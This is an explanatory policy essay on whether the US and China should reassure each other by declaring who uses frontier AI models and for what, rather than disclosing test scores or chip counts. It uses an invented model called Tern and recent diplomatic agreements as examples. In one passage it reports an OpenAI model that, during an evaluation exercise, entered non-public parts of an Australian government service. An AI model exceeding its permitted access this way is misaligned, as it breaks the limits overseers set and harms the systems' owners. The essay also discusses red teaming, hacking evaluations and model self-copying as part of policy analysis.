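# Reassuring rival states by disclosing how frontier AI is used instead of what it can do

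## Why rivals would disclose how they use AI

Use-based transparency means disclosing who uses an AI model, for what purposes and under what controls. States could use it to reassure rivals about their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government that fears a rival's AI programme might fear it less if it knew that the programme mostly served banks, hospitals and software firms. The main alternative is capability transparency, which means disclosing what a model can do, usually through test results. A state could do both. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but not to disclose what they use their models for.

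### The security dilemma

The case for such disclosure starts from the security dilemma, which John Herz named in 1950. A state that arms purely to protect itself cannot prove that motive. Its neighbour has to plan for the worse possibility and arms in turn, which appears to confirm the first state's fears. Both end up with more weapons and less safety, although neither wanted a war. Good intentions alone do not solve this problem, because no government stands above the two states to enforce a promise, and a peaceful leader may be replaced by one who is not.

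The political scientist Robert Jervis used two variables in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to explain why the security dilemma drives some rivals into arms races and leaves others fairly relaxed.

The offence-defence balance is whether attacking is easier than defending. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack. Two states of similar size can both feel safe at once if the defender can spend less, but not if it must spend more. He also asked whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have, which matters most in a crisis. Leaders' beliefs about the balance matter as much as the balance itself. In 1914 Europe's general staffs expected the attacker to win quickly, but machine guns and trenches gave defenders the advantage.

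The other variable, distinguishability, is whether an outsider can tell weapons and policies meant for defence from those meant for attack. Jervis combined the two variables into four situations.

| | Outsiders cannot tell defence from offence | Outsiders can tell defence from offence |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous case. States that want only safety must arm like aggressors. | No dilemma in the strict sense, though aggression may pay. Peaceful states can arm in a visibly different way, and they get warning of an attack. |
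| **Defence has the advantage** | The dilemma persists, but both sides may be able to afford enough defence to feel safe. | The safest case. |

In Jervis's scheme, when offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, peaceful states can recognise one another, since a state that buys only defensive weapons has shown something about its plans. States also get warning of an attack, because an aggressor must first acquire offensive weapons where others can see them, and negotiators have something definite to ban. Jervis knew that the line is often blurred (a fort can protect the base from which an army marches out), but for many weapons an informed observer could at least argue about where it lay.

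### Civilian or military comes first

An observer of a frontier model first has to determine whether a given use is military at all. Tanks, forts and missiles are plainly military, so the argument about them is over what kind of military object they are. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have made the distinction between civilian and military uses central to their work on dual-use technology, meaning technology that has both.

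Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart from outside because the same copy of a model, in the same building, can answer a bank's customers in the morning and sort an army's intelligence reports in the afternoon without any physical change. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists the uses that attract armed forces to AI: collecting and analysing intelligence, supporting decisions, recommending targets, command and control, steering autonomous vehicles, and routine back-office work. Much of this is office work, so half the list looks like what civilian organisations do, and a logistics clerk in the army may type very similar requests to one at a supermarket.

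Civilian and military AI differ in their end use, the purpose that a model's output serves. Scheduling lorries for a supermarket and scheduling them for an invasion are different end uses, even if the computation is nearly the same. So distinguishability, applied to AI, mostly means how easily an outsider can tell civilian use from military use. Jervis's original question, whether defence can be told from offence, still applies to the military uses. A model that searches software for flaws helps both the engineer who wants to repair them and the intelligence officer who wants to break in. But an observer who cannot identify the military uses cannot begin to judge whether they are defensive or offensive.

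A declaration of use mainly covers inference, which means running a finished model to get answers, because a model acquires users and purposes mainly at that stage. Training builds the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well on very large amounts of data. Training a general-purpose model reveals little about its end use, since the same run can produce a model for both a hospital and a general staff. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model with a little more training, for instance on a navy's maintenance records, and may give a hint of its end use.

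### One model, two descriptions

The developer of Tern, an imaginary frontier model, wants to reassure a foreign government. Every figure below is invented. Under capability transparency, the developer gives the government Tern's test scores.

| Test | Tern's result |
|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a skilled engineer eight hours | Completes 71% |
| Finding flaws that testers planted in large programs | Finds 38 of 50 |
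| Expert questions on laboratory work with viruses | Answers 84% correctly |
| Planning supply routes in a simulated war | Beats human planners in 6 games of 10 |

Under use-based transparency it hands over a different sheet.

| User | Purpose | Share of computing time | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 businesses | Customer support, programming, paperwork | 81% | Access only through the developer's servers; the developer keeps logs for a year |
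| Developer's own researchers | Designing and testing the next model | 9% | Access for 300 named staff |
| Health ministry | Hospital scheduling | 6% | Government data centre, with an outside auditor |
| Defence ministry | Translation, ordering spare parts | 4% | Separate network; the contract forbids choosing targets |

A foreign general can tell from the scores that Tern would greatly help a unit of military hackers, but not whether such a unit has it. The scores would be the same if the developer had sold Tern only to the navy. They would also show a competitor roughly how far behind it was, which is one reason a developer or its government may prefer to keep them private.

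The same general, given the table of users, learns where Tern is used but not what it could do there. Four per cent of a very large amount of computing may still support a lot of military planning. The defence ministry's entry describes a contract, and the ministry could ask for a new one next month. Disclosing the table also has a drawback for the state, because it reveals that the armed forces depend on a particular supplier, and for what.

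Both sheets are also only declarations. The use sheet describes declared deployments, meaning the models, locations, users and purposes that a company or state has reported. Establishing whether the defence ministry really uses the model only for translation requires verification, which means checking that a declaration is true and complete, using evidence that the declaring side does not fully control. Completeness is harder to check than truth, because an inspector could confirm all four rows of Tern's sheet and still miss a fifth user whom the developer had left out.

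### Disclosure as a confidence-building measure

Handing over such a sheet would be a confidence-building measure. These are voluntary steps, such as notifications or exchanges of data, that lower the risk of misreading between rivals without limiting their forces. Lonergan defines them similarly, as non-binding efforts to reduce opacity and ease communication, in the hope of lowering tension and the chance of accidental escalation. Rivals adopted many such measures during the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states agreed, without reducing their forces, to announce any military manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops at least three weeks ahead, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion.

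Arms control differs from disclosure because it limits what states may have or do. The naval treaty that five powers signed in Washington in 1922, for example, capped the tonnage of their battleships. Verification is separate, and both arms control and disclosure can exist with or without it. The 1922 treaty had no inspectors. The Helsinki notifications began with no right of inspection, and the same thirty-five states added one at Stockholm in 1986.

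A confidence-building measure succeeds if it prevents a mistaken fear, so disclosing how AI is used can succeed without stopping anybody from building anything. People often reject disclosure because it would not stop them, but its supporters do not need it to. Disclosure does nothing about a justified fear, and if a rival really is planning an attack, an accurate account of its plans should cause alarm.

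### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was their countries' first such agreement, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, and it followed months in which China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks.

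Under Donald Trump, the subject moved into the trade talks. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May 2026 with a more pragmatic approach to AI issues. In September, before Xi's state visit to Washington, American officials proposed a dialogue through which each government could notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. According to Lonergan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the proposal as a move from opacity towards transparency. China's commerce ministry described the September talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

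The state visit turned the proposal into a short agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) devotes one of its eight items to AI. That item provides for a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November 2026, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House version has the same elements but uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for "artificial intelligence". The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

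Neither government has publicly settled how the incident channel will be used. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's worry that, without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical accident as an attack. It also mentions an incident of roughly the kind that might be reported through the channel. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. If the service had been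 Chinese, a prompt message from Washington could have been very useful. But it would have explained only that accident, and would not have told Beijing who uses OpenAI's models from day to day.

Bessent set out an agenda for the November exchange in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises it as sharing testing methods and creating the direct alert channel. Bessent also wanted to discuss human authority over consequential decisions. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither such authority nor testing before release. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange.

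Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the margins of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for human control of the technology, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism. Public accounts of the summit cover the leaders' own talks and do not make clear whether officials held the promised exchange in a separate session.

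The most specific claim came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The claim rests on Bessent's account for now, but if Beijing confirms it in those terms, the agreement would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to major military action in general.

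The Lima statement and Bessent's Shenzhen claim come closest to covering end use, since both concern a particular use of AI. But each is a promise about how a state will make certain decisions. Neither requires anyone to report which military units have a frontier model or what they do with it, and a state could keep both promises while using AI to pick every target on a list that an officer then approves. The incident channel covers accidents. Sharing testing methods is only a small step towards capability transparency, because two governments can compare how they test without sharing their scores. The dialogue on "risks and benefits" could cover end use if both sides wish, but neither side has published anything that puts it on the agenda.

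### Where the disagreement lies

There are three positions on what rival states should disclose about their AI, if anything. Proponents of use-based transparency, which Hickey has developed into a framework, argue that states could calm a rival by declaring who uses their AI, for what purposes and under what controls, without revealing what their best models can do. Others would have states disclose capability and computing power instead, because they think these set the upper limit of the danger, while uses can change at will. Sceptics expect neither kind of disclosure to reassure, because a government that distrusts its rival will discount whatever it cannot check and may find new reasons for alarm in what it can.

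Much of the disagreement is about five questions, all of which apply to Tern's table of users. Can an outsider check that the businesses, ministries and researchers are using the model as declared, and that no user is missing? How quickly could the developer switch the computing that now serves 40,000 businesses to the defence ministry? How much would a national-security exemption, which excludes military, defence or intelligence uses from a law, remove from the table before any foreigner saw it? How should states treat the developer's own researchers, whose work is civilian on paper but may produce a far stronger model that anyone could then put to military use? If the rival's government knew that every row was true, would it change its mind?

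## The case for disclosing users, purposes and controls

Before the American election of November 2024, the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a broad version of this case in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. He argues that a developer or an army that cannot tell whether its rivals are taking precautions has a reason to cut corners, so good evidence that one side is being careful makes it easier for the other to be careful too. He therefore wants companies, governments and armed forces to be able to show outsiders that their AI is benign.

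By "benign" Brundage means that an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, poses no significant danger to third parties. The definition is deliberately narrow. A country may lose export markets to a rival with better AI, and Brundage does not count that as a danger. He also leaves out war and deliberate deterrence, since a state that wants to frighten its enemy has no wish to look harmless. Within those limits, outsiders should have high confidence in four things:

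1. The developer or deployer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help somebody else to cause one, or guard its technology so badly that a thief could.
2. Its statements about how it assesses and reduces risks are complete and accurate.
3. Its statements about how people use its technology, and how it restricts that use, are complete and accurate.
4. It has no current plan to harm others on purpose, and if that changed, outsiders would see signs of the change early enough to act.

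The statements about use and the early signs of a change matter most between states. A table of users like Tern's would have to be complete as well as accurate, and completeness is harder to check. The promise of early signs requires less trust from a rival than it may seem to. Beijing would only have to believe that it would notice a change in time to respond, not that Washington will stay peaceful forever. Jervis saw the same advantage in plainly offensive weapons, since an aggressor has to acquire them where others can watch.

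Brundage accepts that this is hard, because one AI system can do both harmless and harmful work, and evidence that it is doing harmless work may expose trade secrets, private data or military weaknesses. He is encouraged by nuclear arms control, which brought rival inspectors into weapons facilities, and by chemical factories, where inspectors check for weapons production while protecting the owner's secrets. A neutral auditor could examine the evidence about an AI system and vouch for a claim without sharing that evidence. Rivals could also release information in small steps, each waiting for the other to match its last step before taking the next. Brundage would start with commercial systems and leave military ones until the methods had proved reliable.

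### Where an outsider can tell civilian from military

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) looked for the points at which an outsider has the best chance of recognising a military use of foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks, and they include frontier models. The dilemma is that they raise productivity across a country's economy and strengthen its army at the same time. Every major state will want them everywhere, and its rivals will have to work out what each one is for.

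Hickey applied Vaynman and Volpe's idea of civilian-military distinguishability to four stages in a model's life: its inputs, its capabilities, the system built around it, and its deployment. The system includes hardware, software and data feeds. He rated the components of each stage as follows.

| Stage | Component | Distinguishability | Hickey's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data | Low | Training data is mostly too general to show a purpose, though fine-tuning data can reveal more. |
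| | Algorithms | Very low | Developers guard the details, and a finished model fits into files small enough to move unnoticed. |
| | Computing power | Low to medium | Outsiders can track advanced chips and the machines that make them, but the chips serve many purposes. |
| Capabilities | Generality | Falls as models become more general | Long-term planning helps a company as well as a general staff. |
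| | Knowledge of a field | Falls as models improve in key fields | In biology, for example, necessary research and risky work can look alike. |
| | Uncertainty about capabilities | Falls as uncertainty grows | Progress in particular fields is hard to predict, and armies test in secret. |
| System | Hardware | High | Weapons are specialised, and observers can watch how a state tests and deploys them. |
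| | Software | Medium | A customer-service chatbot could be adapted for military communications, but a provider can police misuse. |
| | Information environment | Medium | Models make forgery cheaper but also help analysts sift satellite and sensor data. |
| Deployment | Specialisation | Rises as civilian and military versions diverge | A drone needs to navigate with a small computer on board, while an office assistant can run in a distant data centre. |
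| | Spillover | Falls as civilian advances carry over to the military | Better scientific research can lead to better weapons. |

The system stage is the only one where every component rates medium or higher. Inputs score badly throughout, and distinguishability at the capability stage gets worse as models improve. Deployment could score well or badly, but governments and companies have some control over the result because they can keep military versions separate and make rules about who may use what. Hickey's most direct statement of the case is that "whether a system is civilian or military depends on who the user is", and no test of the model can establish who that is.

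These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and the only "high" rating is for hardware, meaning weapons and their platforms. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system. Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in 2009 because, in Hickey's account, it would do little against Russian missiles, which made it believable that the Americans were defending against Iran. But satellites can already see ships and launchers, so declarations are more useful for software they can't photograph, such as a model that orders spare parts inside a defence ministry.

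Hickey wants states to share test results and inspect the capabilities of each other's models, as well as disclose how they use AI. He considers limits on weapons platforms more practical than limits on the models themselves.

Several facts behind the framework have changed since July 2024. Hickey wrote then that every company producing frontier models was American, so the companies' own rules against misuse kept some military users away. By November 2026, according to AsiaOne, Bessent was urging American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Declarations from American companies would now cover only one side of the rivalry.

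Hickey also described military use of foundation models as very limited, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points to partnerships between defence contractors and prominent AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Hickey's view that models had little ability to inflict harm is out of date too, as the OpenAI model that got into an Australian government service showed. He thought models did mostly digital work, whereas Lonergan now counts autonomous manoeuvre and target acquisition among AI's military attractions.

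These changes strengthen the case for declaring uses, because there is now a good deal of military use to declare, but they also weaken it. Hickey argued that civilian and military AI become harder to tell apart when gains in one quickly carry over to the other, and in 2024 he judged that little was carrying over. If the same companies now supply both banks and armies, a rival has more reason to treat a bank's model as a military asset.

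### Why test scores are a poor substitute

Test scores provide little evidence of intent, because Tern would get the same scores whoever used it. Shoker, Reddie, Hickey and colleagues (2024) wrote in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that "possession of the technology cannot predict how a party intends to use it". For example, a model that helps doctors diagnose patients could also help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield.

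When a capability becomes public without a stated purpose, a rival may assume one. Patell and Guest give the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. They quote a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's capabilities to the power of the American state. Unlike the result of a Go match, a statement of who was using AlphaGo and for what would have addressed that concern, even if the researchers had not believed it.

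Shoker and colleagues drew a different lesson, that states should exchange test results because they could otherwise bluff about what their AI can do. They also think that a state that has already disclosed a flaw in its system will find it easier to convince a rival, after an incident, that the system malfunctioned. This is a good argument for using test results to explain accidents, but it doesn't show that they reveal what a state plans to do.

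Publishing capabilities can also do harm. Patell and Guest warn that a government that sees American AI as a severe enough threat may take extreme preventive action, or develop its own AI more recklessly to keep up. Publishing an excellent score on a hacking test, even for the sake of openness, could push a rival toward either response. Hickey imagines a test showing that a model can find mobile nuclear launchers. The result would alarm the launchers' owner, who relies on their staying hidden, so the state that ran the test might reasonably keep it secret.

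Disclosing capabilities would also help thieves, who could use a table of scores to see which model is worth stealing. The information needed to check a claim about capabilities may also help others build more capable systems, as Patell and Guest point out. Under Brundage's first condition, weak protection against theft already counts as a danger to third parties.

How serious the worry about secrecy is depends on the model. Hickey notes that anyone can test a model that is already on public sale, so sharing those results usually gives away little. Shoker and colleagues add that tests can show what a model does with less risk of revealing how its developer built it. The worry is much more serious for unreleased and military models, which rivals also have most reason to fear. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that governments choose whether to reveal a capability,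 and also how and through which channels. A private briefing would keep the scores from most thieves, but the government that received them would find them no less alarming.

### Limits on uses have a long history

States have often agreed to limit a particular use of a technology they had no intention of giving up. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, compares a promise to keep AI out of war with one in the late nineteenth century to keep industry out of war. No great power would have made such a promise, and nobody could have said whether a civilian railway that carried troops would break it. But governments did agree to ban exploding bullets in 1868, expanding bullets in 1899 and later poison gas, without having to restrict civilian engineering or chemistry.

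More recently, states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies kept others, including "dazzlers" that blind temporarily. CNAS concludes from this that a ban on a new weapon is more likely to last if it concerns what the weapon is intended to do, because technical details soon go out of date. This lesson suits AI because the technology changes so quickly.

Several recent proposals treat AI this way. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) covers only lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urges Trump and Xi to bring other nuclear powers into the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons, and to have officials work out how to implement and verify it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls on governments whose companies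 produce frontier models to define in law which uses need state oversight, and to create institutions that can punish violations.

Choosing the uses is itself a problem. Brookings, another Washington think tank, argues that an agreement will last only if both sides accept how they decided what to govern. In the understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, by contrast, leaders agreed on a principle first. More than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

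CNAS found that total bans on weapons have mostly lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Early in the twentieth century, for example, governments tried to restrict which ships submarines could sink and which places aircraft could bomb. They held back at first in wartime, but the restrictions then collapsed. With AI, a state could also update its software after inspectors had left, and a rival would probably have no way to see whether it was keeping to a limit on AI in nuclear command.

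This evidence is stronger against limits on wartime use than against declarations, which are meant to prevent misreading in peacetime. CNAS itself notes that complicated rules are more likely to succeed in peacetime, and cites the detailed missile treaties between Washington and Moscow. The obstacles to checking software, however, apply equally to declarations and bans.

### A specimen declaration

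A full declaration would have to cover more than who uses a model. An invented declaration for Tern, the imaginary model, might look like this.

| Item | Declaration | What a rival should learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 40,000 businesses (81% of computing time), the developer's researchers (9%), the health ministry (6%) and the defence ministry (4%). Nobody else has access. | Which parts of the state have the model, and that the developer claims to have listed everyone. |
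| Purposes | Businesses: customer support, programming, paperwork. Researchers: designing and testing the next model. Health ministry: hospital scheduling. Defence ministry: translation, ordering spare parts. | That the army uses the model for support work and not for combat. |
| Places | Five commercial data centres, one health ministry data centre and one defence ministry site, each with its address. No copies anywhere else. | Where to look, and that an eighth site would mean something had changed. |
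| Excluded uses | Choosing targets, steering weapons, breaking into foreign networks, any part in nuclear command. | That the state has ruled out the uses a rival fears most, so that any of them would be a breach. |
| Safeguards | Named accounts for the developer's staff. A year of logs for business customers. An outside auditor at the health ministry. A separate network and a restrictive contract at the defence ministry. | How the developer or an auditor might notice a forbidden use. |
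| Notice | Ninety days' warning before any new government user, military purpose or site. | How long the rival would have to ask questions or prepare. |

The first line of a declaration can list most users by class, because naming 40,000 businesses would annoy them and tell a rival state very little. Developers may soon sort their users this way for other reasons. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that they build schemes to preserve access for groups such as national cyber security agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and cyber incident response teams in allied states, even when they cut off the general public. A declaration could reuse those classes, although a rival might not be reassured to see "allied cyber security agency" on the list, because people who can find holes in software can also exploit them.

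The list of places resembles a measure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Early in that plan, the United States and China would exchange information about their hardware and about how many data centres and large models exceed agreed thresholds. Tern's declaration also lists who uses each government site, which a count of data centres would not show. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could confine a model to approved devices. A state might eventually use such chips to support its claim that no other copies exist.

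The uses a state rules out need plain wording. CNAS found that agreements work best when everyone can tell what is banned, as with "no gas". "No choosing targets" is much closer to that than "responsible military use". The two governments would still have to agree on whether a model that ranks intelligence reports about enemy vehicles counts as helping to choose targets.

The model's own behaviour could be one safeguard. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. Tern might then refuse to help plan an attack on a foreign power grid. They consider such a commitment a useful signal but a weak guarantee, because training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour and anyone who holds a copy of the model can cheaply undo it. The defence ministry runs Tern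 on a separate network, so the developer might not even learn that someone there had undone the training.

The promise of notice corresponds to Brundage's demand for early signs of a change. A government preparing a surprise attack would break the promise, so a rival could not rely on it alone. It would be more valuable combined with the list of sites and users, because a new military data centre that appeared without notice would itself be a warning. Hickey adds that a slow conversion from civilian to military use is easier to recognise than a quick one.

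### A true list with something missing

A rival could believe everything in Tern's declaration and still have good reason to worry, because the same developer might have secretly built a second model for the intelligence service. The declaration would still be accurate, but it would not cover the deployment that mattered.

Part of the remedy is to require each state to declare every model above a certain size and account for all the computing time at its large data centres. A state then cannot leave out a substantial user without falsifying another entry or hiding a building. Inspectors, spies or employees have a better chance of exposing a false declaration than of guessing at a user nobody mentioned.

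Brundage proposes a global system of rewards for employees and others who report false claims, modelled on the bounties that the American financial regulator pays for reports of fraud. Someone might reveal a secret data centre full of black-market chips, or a laboratory that showed its auditors the wrong model. He recognises that money could also tempt people to invent violations or leak dangerous technology, and that whistleblowers could face great risks, especially in military programmes. An engineer in a Chinese or American weapons laboratory would risk a long prison sentence or worse, so the scheme would probably work better for companies than for armies.

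He also concedes to those who would disclose computing power that, unless outsiders can rule out large hidden projects, they will view competing governments with suspicion even after some of those governments' projects have proved benign. Patell and Guest similarly think that proving no unknown, highly capable system exists might require fairly invasive tracking of computing power. So a complete account of uses needs at least a rough account of the chips, but not the test scores.

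A declaration can give a rival good evidence against a large secret deployment but only weak evidence against a small one. Planning strikes on a few hundred targets, for example, might take so little of Tern's computing time that the defence ministry could hide it in the 4 per cent it says it spends on translation and spare parts.

The best reply is that a rival may not need certainty. Patell and Guest argue that a rival government unsure what American AI can do and how Washington wants to use it might need only somewhat more confidence in its own safety to decide against a preventive war. They expect reassurance to help much less if that government already believes the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it to threaten the rival's survival.

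## The case for disclosing capability and computing power instead

Every row of Tern's declaration describes a choice that the declaring state could reverse, so a government reassured by it could lose that reassurance overnight. Advocates of disclosing capability and computing power instead start from this weakness. Because intentions can change within days, they think a prudent government should plan against what its rival could do, whatever the rival is doing now.

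In the 1970s, for example, the United States sold the Shah of Iran nearly eighty F-14 fighters. Washington knew who would fly them and why. A revolution overthrew the Shah in early 1979, and the planes passed to a government that regarded the United States as an enemy. A 1978 declaration of how the planes were used, even if accurate, would have been worthless a year later, but a 1978 count of them would still have been roughly right.

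Wrongly trusting a rival's declaration is also more dangerous than overestimating the rival, because the first mistake could lose a war and the second wastes money. But two governments that both plan for the worst are already in the security dilemma. Supporters of disclosing capability can reply that secrecy makes this worse, since cautious officials who don't know what a rival can do will guess high. Good information about capability would at least limit the worst case they plan for.

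### Testing each other's models

Many developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. A workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using these cards between states. Its proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), add that a military system's card should cover the danger of operators relying too much on the system. This information could help foreigners interpret an accident.

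However, a card is hard for outsiders to check. Developers often document the base model, before the training that makes it safer, but release only the safer version. A foreign tester trying to reproduce the results would therefore be testing a different model. Rivals may also have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

The workshop therefore also recommended joint red teaming. Its precedent was Locked Shields, a cyber defence exercise run by a NATO centre, which drew more than two thousand experts from thirty-two countries in 2022. Developers could also share test questions, for instance on chemical and biological weapons, to check whether each other's models refuse to answer. American export rules restrict the technical information foreigners may receive, so many laboratories test only with material the rules do not cover. Shoker and colleagues admit that even a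 simulation exercise can be hard to organise where trust is low.

Hickey's proposal for a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies" is more ambitious. Members of the 1992 Open Skies Treaty flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Under the digital version, states would examine one another's models through structured tests and red teaming. They might use the treaty to check compliance with an agreed ban on certain model abilities, such as self-copying. Hickey expects allies to go first and proposes that the United States and China begin with less sensitive subjects.

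The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a lighter, domestic version, in which a company would announce that it had reached a major new capability without explaining how. The company could stay anonymous by reporting through a government institute. Foreign governments would also read the announcement, but they would have no way to test it.

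### Counting chips

Computing power gives an earlier warning than capability tests, because a state has to collect chips before it can train a large model, and nobody can test a model until it exists. Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A frontier model takes so many of these operations that its developer needs thousands of specialised chips, a large electricity supply and a building with heavy cooling equipment.

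According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts. That is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a unit of computing power. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory used with them.

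Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI searched permits, company documents and satellite images, and found sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of those chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so an intelligence service should do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

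### A draft agreement with numbers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows what declaring computing power might involve. Its drafters, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop anyone from building AI that could destroy humanity, so their agreement would ban much that a confidence-building measure would leave alone. Its main rules are as follows.

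| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any other training | Above 10²² operations | The state reports it beforehand, with all the code and data and an estimate of the operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve. |
| Any training | Below 10²² operations | No report |
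| Keeping chips together or networked | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 | The state keeps them at a declared site and registers their location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days. |
| Moving AI chips | Any planned transfer | Fourteen days' notice, and approval before the move |

The limit on chips helps enforce the ban on large training runs. Sixteen H100s, running efficiently, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the reporting threshold, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban. Somebody with a small undeclared cluster could therefore cross the reporting threshold but would struggle to reach the ban. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

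The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do. They chose to limit the number of computing operations used in training because a developer can estimate that number before training a model, while nobody can confidently predict the model's abilities.

States that only wanted to reassure each other could keep the registers and the advance notice and drop the bans. They would probably drop the code and data too, since these would reveal far more to a competitor than Tern's table of users. In the early stage of the draft's plan, Washington and Beijing would exchange information about hardware and data centres and warn each other of major training runs and deployments. Although the plan is built on counting operations, they would also confidentially disclose the purpose and capabilities of their most consequential systems once a year.

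### What a test can miss

Hickey warns that tests built around scenarios chosen in advance may miss dangers that nobody has identified, and recommends red teaming partly for that reason. The test questions may also have been in a model's training data, which would make the model look more capable than it is.

Some results are too sensitive to share, such as those from Hickey's model that can find mobile nuclear launchers. The questions could be sensitive too. A general who asked to test a rival's model on finding launchers hidden in forests would reveal where he hides his own. Both sides might settle for harmless questions and learn little about the abilities that worry them.

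Another problem is that a model's score depends on how much computation the testers allow it. Without any more training, a model can use extra computation to reason for longer, check its work and correct mistakes, or to make many separate attempts and keep the best. Testers usually measure this computation in tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word, and most tests stop a model after a set number of tokens.

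In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. For the five sets outside cybersecurity, they gave models between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens and let them submit answers repeatedly. Larger token budgets helped substantially in cybersecurity, mathematics and several other fields, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. A test with a fixed budget may therefore understate the best models' capabilities by more each year.

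*More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures how much larger token budgets improve models' hacking. The institute estimated the length of the longest task that a model could complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

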